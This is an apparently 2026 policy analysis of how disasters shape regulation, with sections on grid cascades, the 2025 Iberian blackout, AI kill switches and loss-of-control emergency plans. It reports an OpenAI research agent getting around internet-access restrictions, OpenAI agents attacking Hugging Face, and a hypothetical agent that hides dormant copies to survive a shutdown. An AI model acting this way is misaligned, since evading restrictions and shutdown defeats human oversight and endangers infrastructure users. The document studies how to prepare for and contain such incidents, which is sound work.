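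### Five warnings compared

| Case | Harm | Was the cause clear? | Did harm cross borders? | What was ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable health effects | Yes | No | A national regulator | Stricter US rules, voluntary international guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, perhaps 4,000 or more in the long run | Yes | Yes, across Europe | An international agency with draft guidelines | Two conventions in five months |
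| Fukushima, 2011 | One official radiation death, over 2,300 linked to evacuation | Yes | Very little | The same agency and several treaties | A non-binding plan |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Mostly forecast, such as skin cancers | Suspected, proved later | Yes, worldwide | A framework treaty and likely substitutes | Binding cuts in 1987 |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | About 14.9 million excess deaths in two years | The virus, but not its origin | Yes, worldwide | An international agency and binding health rules | A treaty text in 2025 with weak enforcement |

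The number of deaths in a disaster does not reliably predict the response. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania gave the 2 million people around it an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission still tightened its rules on plant design, operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

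Public opinion turned against nuclear power quickly after Three Mile Island, then partly recovered. Resources, a magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than forty polls. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August but fell again when a presidential commission reported in October. Opponents then led for only a few weeks, which would have given campaigners little time to use that lead. By January 1980 supporters were ahead by 12 points.

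The same polls suggest that the accident frightened people without changing their general view of the technology much. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only 2 points higher just after the accident than six months earlier. Some people concluded that the safety systems had worked, and others that only luck had prevented a catastrophe, largely according to what they already thought. Resources reported separately that opposition abroad grew in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and may even have fallen in France.

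After the Three Mile Island accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided that a binding agreement on nuclear emergencies would take too long, so it issued voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985, which served as a draft for later treaties. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted to the accident. Governments then negotiated two conventions in four months and adopted them on 26 September, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). One requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other requires them to cooperate on emergency help. The reporting convention came into force a month after it was adopted and now has 136 parties, according to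 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

This fits Kingdon's account well. Fallout over Europe and two days of Soviet silence had made it obvious that a duty to report accidents was missing. The IAEA already had guidelines and lawyers, the Soviet Union was a member, and both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev publicly backed stronger cooperation. But the conventions also required little of governments, which could sign both without rebuilding any reactors. A convention on the safety of the power stations took until 1994, and it contains no specific technical standards.

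Governments resisted stricter international rules after the Fukushima disaster. A tsunami disabled the Japanese nuclear plant in March 2011, and ten days later the head of the IAEA said that the international emergency framework reflected "the realities of the 1980s", as Diplomatic Courier reported. Russia and Switzerland wanted compulsory safety standards and inspections. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan.

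Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment that would have set safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones. Countries with old reactors, especially the United States, objected that they might have to close them. Opponents could block the amendment fairly easily because it needed a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. In February 2015, the parties settled for another non-binding statement.

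Also unlike Chernobyl, Fukushima did little harm outside its own country, and the government did not hide the accident for days. The law had changed too. One of the IAEA's lawyers has pointed out that there were few treaties on civil nuclear power under the IAEA in 1986. Chernobyl led governments to fill the most obvious gaps, so fewer were left by 2011. The weaker response to Fukushima is therefore not good evidence that people cared less.

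The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case, partly because governments acted without a deadly disaster first. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The industry resisted controls for a decade. Governments agreed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required binding cuts. By the time of the signing, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Scientists were still confirming that CFCs caused the hole when the protocol was signed, so governments can evidently agree to binding cuts without firm proof.

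COVID-19 had by far the most victims, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but the resulting treaty was modest. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted a text in May 2025, without the United States. The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it, and negotiators left the hardest question, how countries share pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for an annex. The dispute over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory made it harder for China and the United States to cooperate.

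The pandemic also turned some voters against the institutions that handled it. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws weakening the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Some of those powers had been open to abuse, so the laws were not simply a mistake. An AI disaster could similarly leave the agency in charge with less authority than before.

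Five famous cases cannot establish a rule, and five others might show a different pattern. Still, the results are better explained by how much powerful countries and companies stood to lose from the proposed measure than by the size of the disaster. An existing institution helped in 1986 but was not enough in 2011 or after COVID-19. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster could quickly produce a treaty requiring governments to report AI incidents to one another. Limits on training powerful models would be much harder to agree on, because the United States and China would lose the most from them.

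### Would an AI disaster work as a warning?

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI published a checklist for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. It has seven graded criteria. An eighth, whether a good policy is ready, they leave ungraded because it depends little on the kind of disaster. Their reasoning about a cyberattack on infrastructure runs roughly as follows:

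| Criterion | Question | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Will it happen at all? | Probably, since hackers did this before AI agents existed |
| Timing | Will it come early enough to act on? | Probably, since capable agents are already available |
| Vividness | Will people feel it? | Yes, if it stops something they use every day |
| Suddenness | Will there be a single shocking moment? | Doubtful, if smaller attacks come first |
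| Surprise | Will it change what people believe? | Doubtful, unless it is unusually severe |
| Attribution | Will people think AI caused it? | Probably, because attackers now use AI routinely |
| Backlash | Will it turn people against developing AI? | Doubtful, because AI is also a defence |

Technical damage can be a poor guide to how vividly the public remembers an incident. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours, and hardly anyone outside the security industry remembers it. The Colonial Pipeline hackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but millions of Americans remember the queues for petrol.

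Attribution is probably harder than the checklist implies. The checklist requires only that people believe AI was to blame, which is a lower standard than a court would apply. But people disagreed for weeks about AI's part in the Binance theft, and AI's role in the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota remains unconfirmed. If an AI system caused deaths in many hospitals, one hospital might first blame a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators connected the cases, much of the public would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story.

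An AI disaster mainly changes the views of people who were unsure how common such disasters are. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI disasters are rare, at 1 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent chance that they are common, at 10 per cent a year. That person's overall estimate of the chance of a disaster next year is 2.8 per cent. If one happens, the chance that disasters are common rises to 71 per cent (0.02/0.028), and the estimate for the following year rises to 7.4 per cent. Someone who was already certain of either rate would not change their estimate, and a person certain of the 1 per cent rate would put the disaster down to bad luck.

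The checklist is more useful for finding the weak points of a particular scenario than for estimating a probability. If the four stronger criteria in the table each had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the three doubtful ones each had a 40 per cent chance, and all were independent, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 4 per cent. That figure is too pessimistic because the criteria overlap. A severe attack, for example, would also be more vivid, sudden and surprising. Nor are all seven necessary, since the thinning of the ozone layer led to a treaty even though it was gradual and nobody could see it.

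A pandemic that someone created with AI would be far more vivid than a power cut, but it would do badly on the last two criteria. Investigators might not be able to tell from a pathogen's genes whether its maker had used a chatbot. People would also want AI to help develop vaccines, so the disaster could become an argument for building better models faster.

### Restraint, more AI, or neither

Three Mile Island, often cited as evidence that a disaster would bring restraint, is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. American utilities stopped building reactors after the accident, but they had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because construction costs were rising and demand for power was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident worsened the problems of an industry already in decline, whereas AI companies in 2026 have more demand than their computers can meet.

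The opposing view is that a disaster would lead governments to buy more AI. After a cyberattack, defensive AI would be the easiest thing to propose, because it is already for sale and nobody would lose from it. Some companies were making this case before any such disaster. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, called for stronger cyber defences and warned that hospitals and water companies had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The advice may well be right, but Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) points out that it also suits companies that could face demands to stop selling dangerous models while they insist that only their products can contain the damage.

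Which of these happens may depend on who caused the disaster. If a foreign state had used AI to attack the power grid, voters would mostly blame that state and want better defences. If an American company had lost control of its own agents, voters would mostly blame the company, and buying more of its products would make little sense as a response.

A third group thinks that waiting for a disaster is a mistake, and that some people who say they hope for a warning shot no longer notice that they are hoping for deaths. Governments agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 without a catastrophe in either place. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 harmed almost nobody at the time, but within about a year it had led to an international summit in Britain and new government institutes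 for testing AI. The group also argues that politicians should be easier to persuade about AI than about other dangers, because the worst outcomes would kill them too.

These examples show that some kinds of action don't require a disaster. They are weaker evidence about expensive action, since nobody was mining Antarctica or making money from nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 2023 summit produced only a non-binding declaration. Still, the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because getting a law passed takes a tested proposal, allies and a public that understands the danger, whether or not a disaster opens a policy window.

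### When the response does more harm than the disaster

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. In the following months, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year, six times the number of passengers and crew who had died on the four planes. In 2009 the economist Garrick Blalock and colleagues adjusted for weather and other influences and estimated that the eventual total was as high as 2,300.

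Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) questioned this explanation. They found that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the north-eastern United States, where drink- and drug-driving had also increased, and they thought stress explained the rise better than a switch from planes to cars. Either way, the deaths would be a result of the attacks that no list of victims includes. But the remedy would be different, because reassuring people about air safety would not reduce drink-driving caused by stress.

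The wars that followed September 11 did far more damage than the attacks. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in the main war zones since 2001 has directly killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people, more than 300 times as many as the attacks, and that the wars cost the United States about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. These totals use a broad definition of the wars that resulted from September 11, which includes Syria and Yemen, whose civil wars had causes of their own, and Iraq, which had no part in the attacks. The project estimates about 176,000 deaths in Afghanistan alone, still nearly 60 times the number on September 11. Some of those people might have died anyway, since Afghanistan was already at war in 2001, and nobody knows how many attacks the invasion prevented.

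Germany's reaction to Fukushima is the closest precedent for banning a technology after a disaster. Within days of the accident the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer it decided to close the rest by the end of 2022. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what German power stations did with what they would have done if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of that cost came from about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, a rate that would exceed the death toll of the Fukushima evacuation within three years.

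The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The result assumes that the reactors would otherwise have stayed open, but a 2002 law had already scheduled their closure, and the government had extended their lives only a few months before Fukushima. The accident caused the phase-out only in combination with political conditions specific to Germany, including a strong Green movement and an approaching state election. The value of avoiding a rare nuclear disaster is also hard to estimate, although Jarvis and colleagues judged it to be much smaller than the cost of the pollution.

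AI would raise the same problem. Suppose a fault in a diagnostic tool kills 60 patients and hospitals everywhere withdraw it. If the tool had been saving 200 lives a year, within four months the withdrawal would have led to more deaths than the fault did. But if the fault could kill 5,000 people next time, keeping the tool would be reckless. Regulators would need to know both how many lives the tool saves and how many the fault could take, and the deaths a tool prevents get much less publicity than the ones it causes.

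### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The AI incidents of 2026 were all far less severe than Chernobyl, but there were enough of them to test some of these ideas. The clearest reaction to the attack on Hugging Face came from employees of AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

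The incident probably added signatures and urgency, but much of the leaders' support came earlier. In June, before the attack, Amodei had called for binding regulation, and OpenAI had proposed an international body with the power to slow development. A dispute within the White House had stalled federal policy at the time, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported.

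Companies changed some of their practices. In September an OpenAI research agent got around restrictions on its internet access to contact an outside chatbot. Freedom Bunker, a weak source but one that quotes a dated company update, reports that OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work involving tools for its most capable models while it checked its fixes. If so, the pause was a direct and costly response to the incident, but a temporary one. Competition between the companies continued. On 28 August, six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Fortune (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

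In September, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the most public attention. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that received more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This supports the view that a warning can draw public attention without a disaster, though the summer's incidents may have made readers more receptive.

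To show that the incidents changed public opinion, however, pollsters would need to have asked the same question in the same words before and after July, as Harris did around Three Mile Island. Hostility to AI was also already high before July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that someone had tried to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at his home. A later edition of *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, until September, most public anger had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

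The industry's spending on elections also predates the incidents. By February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's competitors were backing campaign groups that wanted to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws. Axios reported that one of these groups, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million.

Anger about jobs and power bills may also influence Congress more. Signé describes a 2024 study in which public attention to AI on social media influenced what members of Congress talked about when the attention was to economic issues, but not when it was to ethical ones. Voters who worry about their electricity bills may therefore do more to bring about AI regulation than voters who worry about rogue agents, though the resulting laws may do little about the agents.

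Federal law has changed least. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI, but it has not passed. The incidents gave supporters better examples to cite, but there is little sign that they won the bill many more votes. Stronger legislation would also still need President Trump's signature.

### The companies' plans for the aftermath

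AI companies have been preparing for a much larger incident. According to the Axios report of 9 October 2026, which Ya Libnan reprinted, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They expected the public to be angry at the companies, and at Trump for his reluctance to regulate them. Many insiders in the report forecast a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

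The companies considered two triggers. In one, a swarm of agents escapes from a company's internal tests, and in the other, someone finds a destructive use for a model already on sale. The first calls for stricter testing rules and the second for limits on sales, and neither measure would prevent the other kind of incident.

Most of the planning concerned Congress. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the proposals politicians would turn to after a disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they were preparing the solution before the problem occurred. This is sensible and may even produce better laws, since few politicians understand the technology. It also gives the companies an advantage over anyone who starts drafting proposals after a disaster. Signé cites research that calls large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they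 can influence the problem, the solution and the politics at once.

The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November elections, try to act fast and run into obstacles. The economy now depends so heavily on data-centre spending that a sudden halt could cause a recession. Nobody can take back models that people have already downloaded. Members of both parties and some companies support requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could shut down all AI systems, as NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* also notes.

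A theft from South Korean banks shows how hard it could be to write a law that covers the right AI companies. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker used Chinese models to steal data on tens of thousands of customers, then asked Claude, an American model, where to sell it. A law that covered only American companies would not have applied to the models used in the theft.

Party divisions might matter less than usual in a real emergency. A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, though, they agreed fastest on spending money, and banking reform did not become law until July 2010, almost two years after Lehman Brothers failed. If the insiders' forecast is right, the disaster will come between April and October 2027. A law that took as long as the banking reforms would arrive in 2029, under the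 next president.

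## What stops a cascade and how services are restored

The damage from a cascade depends mostly on the equipment, plans and spare supplies that people already have when it starts. These can make the first failure smaller, lower the branching number or shorten recovery. Laws passed after a disaster can only help with later ones.

The branching formula gives a rough idea of how the three combine. If N systems fail at first, each failure causes R others on average, and each system takes D days to repair, the expected loss of service in days is

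N × D/(1 − R).

With N = 100, R = 0.8 and D = 10, the loss is 5,000 days. Halving N, halving D or lowering R to 0.6 would each reduce it to 2,500 days, and doing all three would reduce it to 625. Faster repair also tends to lower R, because many failures happen only when a backup runs out. For example, a hospital with three days of generator fuel can keep running through a two-day power cut.

### Devices that contain a failure

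Power grids survive a sudden loss of generation by shedding load. When a power station disconnects, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal level (50 hertz in Europe). Relays then automatically cut off blocks of customers until supply matches demand. A grid can also split into separate areas, so a collapse in one does not bring down the others. Both happened on 4 November 2006, after a German company switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Overloads split the European grid into three, and more than 15 million customers lost power for up to about two hours, but most of the continent kept power.

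Software companies limit the first failure by releasing updates in stages, and shorten recovery by keeping the old version ready so that they can restore it (a rollback). This works well when a fault is as obvious as CrowdStrike's, but less well when an AI model's wrong answers look plausible. Suppose an update raises a diagnostic model's error rate from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Doctors would have to check about 43,000 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. A rollback also can't undo treatment that patients have already received.

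Pausing trading on stock exchanges gives buyers time to respond, as the five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash. American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day and again at 13 per cent, and they close for the day at 20 per cent. They used the 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020. But a badly chosen threshold can speed up selling. In January 2016 China introduced a halt at 5 per cent and a closure for the day at 7 per cent, then dropped both within a week because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

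Central banks can stop a run by lending to a bank that is sound but short of cash. In the earlier example, a bank has £100 of deposits, £20 in cash, and £85 of loans that would fetch only 60p in the pound if sold today. If the central bank lends it £80 with the loans as security, the bank can pay every depositor, wait for its borrowers to repay the £85, and then repay the central bank. This depends on the central bank knowing what the loans are worth, which would be impossible if an attacker had corrupted the bank's records.

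One backup is to do the work by hand. After ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff kept its smelters running under manual control, although some of its other factories produced far less than usual. Manual work is slower and requires people who remember how to do it. A company that replaces those people with AI agents may still have written instructions but no staff who have ever followed them.

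### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Load shedding failed to stop the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 because the blackout was caused by high voltage, which load shedding makes worse. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The report is a briefing on an investigation by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. AI played no known part, and the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*.

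Grid operators keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Spain could not do this quickly enough. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Operators also had large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to connect them manually, and by 12:32 they had connected only about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so a small further rise was enough to make plants disconnect to protect themselves.

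Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. Both steps left less power flowing through each line, which raised the voltage. They also requested another gas-fired power station to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

At 12:32:57, plants in Granada that were producing 355 megawatts disconnected. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed about a second later by 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage and caused further losses. At 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss, the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed. Customers lost all the power they were using, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Power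 Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

The losses had also pulled down the grid's frequency, so relays cut off pumps and then other customers, as designed. But voltage rises when customers are disconnected, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. The power stations' protection also made things worse. At least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation's summary of the final report.

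Red Eléctrica argues that no protection system could have isolated the failing area, because the grid is so closely connected and nobody could have known in advance which substations would be affected. It puts much of the blame on power stations. The company had planned and run the grid that day, so it had an interest in blaming others. The expert panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

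The lines to France disconnected three seconds before the collapse, which protected the French grid and left it able to help with the restart.

### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. To restart a dead grid, engineers therefore need power from a neighbouring grid or from a plant that can start unaided (a "black start"). Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this. Engineers build a small "island" around each starting plant, adding other power stations and groups of customers gradually, because a large mismatch between supply and demand would shut the island down again. They then connect the islands.

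ENTSO-E (2025) published the main steps, and Red Eléctrica (2025) gives the last one:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France back in use |
| 13:04 | Line from Morocco back in use |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 13:35 | Eastern connection to France back in use |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants complete black starts after failed attempts |
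| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal back in use |
| 21:35 | Southern high-capacity line between Spain and Portugal back in use |
| 00:22 | All of Portugal's transmission grid working |
| About 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission grid working |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand supplied |

Gouverneur (2025) explains in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that, to restore power, Spain relied first on France and Morocco, and Portugal on its own plants. Spain had a live line from abroad after 11 minutes, while Portugal's first successful black start, in which a plant restarts without outside power, came after more than three and a half hours.

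The expert panel credited the quick recovery to thorough procedures and fallback plans, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*. But *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), by the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN, says that engineers had to repeat many steps because their procedures assumed a local power cut, with a working grid nearby. The nuclear plants relied on diesel generators for the 5 to 15 hours it took outside power to return. At a plant already shut down for refuelling, one generator failed to start and another took over.

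Many of the conditions that helped in 2025 might be missing after an AI incident. A fault in software that several countries use to run their grids could leave Spain without a neighbour whose grid still worked. The 2025 collapse did little lasting damage to equipment, so engineers did not have to wait months for new transformers. They could also trust their instruments, and backup batteries and fuel had to last less than a day. Euronews (2026) reported that phone and internet connections still failed in both countries. A week without power would have been far more than seven times as bad, because generators at hospitals and water companies would have run out of fuel while lorry drivers struggled to buy any.

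An attacker can also sabotage repairs. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 disabled the devices that let control rooms operate switches remotely, and interfered with the control rooms' backup power. Engineers restored supplies within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand, which the attackers could not interfere with. A company without manual controls would not have had this option.

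### What happens when a developer switches off a model

An AI developer can cut off everyone who uses a model on its servers, probably within minutes. For customers, this is the same as any other outage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that a kill switch could disrupt work overnight and do economic harm if someone used it too readily. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thought smaller companies would suffer most, because larger ones can afford to use a wider range of models.

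A second supplier helps only if it has capacity to spare. Suppose one model handles 40 per cent of all requests, and two competitors handle 30 per cent each. If the largest goes offline and its customers divide evenly between the others, each competitor has to handle two-thirds more requests. AI companies already struggle to meet demand, so they would have to turn many of these customers away. They would also find it hard to prioritise hospitals, since many hospitals use AI through other companies' products and the developer may not know that those hospitals rely on its model.

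In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes a rule for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Authorities would restrict critical infrastructure once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the restrictions would cause.

This helps prevent overreaction, but it compares the wrong things. Suppose 5,000 companies would each lose £20,000 a day without a certain model, or £700 million in total if it were switched off for a week. An agent running on the model has done £100 million of damage so far, and the total doubles every day. Switching off the model immediately would limit the combined cost of the damage and the shutdown to £800 million. If officials waited until the damage exceeded £700 million, they would act three days later, after £800 million of damage, and the combined cost would be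 £1.5 billion. But if the agent had already stopped for good, switching off the model would achieve nothing, however much damage the agent had done. Officials need to estimate the harm they can still prevent, which is much harder than measuring past damage.

Developers can't switch off openly released models, because anyone may have a copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This can also help defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, and no developer could have taken that model away.

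Repairs are also harder while an agent may still be active. Gruetzemacher separates containing a hostile AI system from neutralising it, and warns that reconnecting networks too early could put people back where they started. An agent might, for example, leave dormant copies on home computers and a program that restarts them when the news reports that the emergency is over. This is speculative, but ordinary hackers also leave ways to get back in. If technicians clean 10,000 computers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of still hiding a copy, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does.

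Technicians can reduce this risk by restoring systems from backups that were never connected to the network, replacing every password and key, and reconnecting a few machines at a time. These steps slow recovery, and each extra day costs money. Organisations that can work safely offline for weeks have time to complete them.

### Should the law require a kill switch?

In July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face attack became public, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to restrict, slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

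The best argument for such a law is that preparing a shutdown is much easier than improvising one. A developer that has practised a shutdown will know which systems to stop, how long that takes and which customers need a warning. The power to slow or restrict a model also gives officials options short of a complete shutdown. Guccione said a kill switch would not by itself make AI secure but would give developers a minimum standard to meet in an emergency.

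Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also feared that companies would do no more than meet the official standard. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not specified who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified. Those objections are reasons to improve the law, since Congress could set out the conditions and require regular drills.

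A kill switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. A legal duty to have a kill switch would not have ended that attack sooner, but a duty to monitor agents might have.

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by October. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms by 16 November. An order to make recommendations does not itself require any developer to install a shutoff mechanism.

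### Emergency plans

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets out what governments should do before an AI system escapes human control. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition and warning signs, track large computing resources, and consider making incident reports mandatory. It also recommends that they protect whistleblowers at AI companies and help prevent the theft of model weights. Most of these measures would help people notice an incident but would do less to keep a hospital open during one. The officials who took part in RAND's crisis exercises also lacked plans for that.

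Gruetzemacher's framework goes further into what to switch off. It recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that actively resist control. For accidents, such as AI agents that react to one another too fast for people to follow, it recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, because the danger should end once the systems are disconnected. Against a hostile system, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that it was safe to stop:

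| Severity | Accident | Hostile AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic shutoffs and human approval within one organisation | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and splitting of national networks | Shutting down data centres and networks, with help from other countries |
| Highest | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

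The main difficulty is that officials may not know which column applies to their incident. The framework leaves detection and verification to later work, but in the first hours of an incident, often nobody knows the cause. Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect systems if the breaker itself fails. That is sensible for a trading program, but a power station or a ventilator may be safer if it keeps running under local control.

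The advice to infrastructure operators is more practical. Power companies should keep physical shutdown controls that hackers cannot bypass, and require two people to be present to restart the equipment. Governments should prepare supplies of food, medicine and backup power for a long shutdown, because officials would be more willing to order one if it would do less harm. These measures would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth having even if no AI system ever escapes control. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life.

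Governments have adopted some of these steps. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, and it protects whistleblowers at those developers. The US government's AI Action Plan covers incident response, but CNAS (2025) described it as a high-level blueprint that left open how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 30 and 60 days for federal agencies to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

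A written plan is weak evidence of readiness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries using better tests, including whether agencies have agreed how to coordinate, have held exercises involving AI since 2024, and publish reviews after incidents. Spain had restoration procedures in 2025 but still had to repeat many steps, because nobody had written the procedures for a nationwide blackout. The European expert panel has since recommended mandatory black-start tests, for example every three years. A hospital could do the equivalent by working without its AI tools for one day each year.

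### Why insurers struggle with simultaneous losses

Insurance shortens recovery by giving companies money to repair and restart. Insurers can do this cheaply when companies' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing £1 million. It expects to pay £10 million a year, and claims will exceed £20 million only about once in 670 years, so £20 million of capital is a comfortable reserve.

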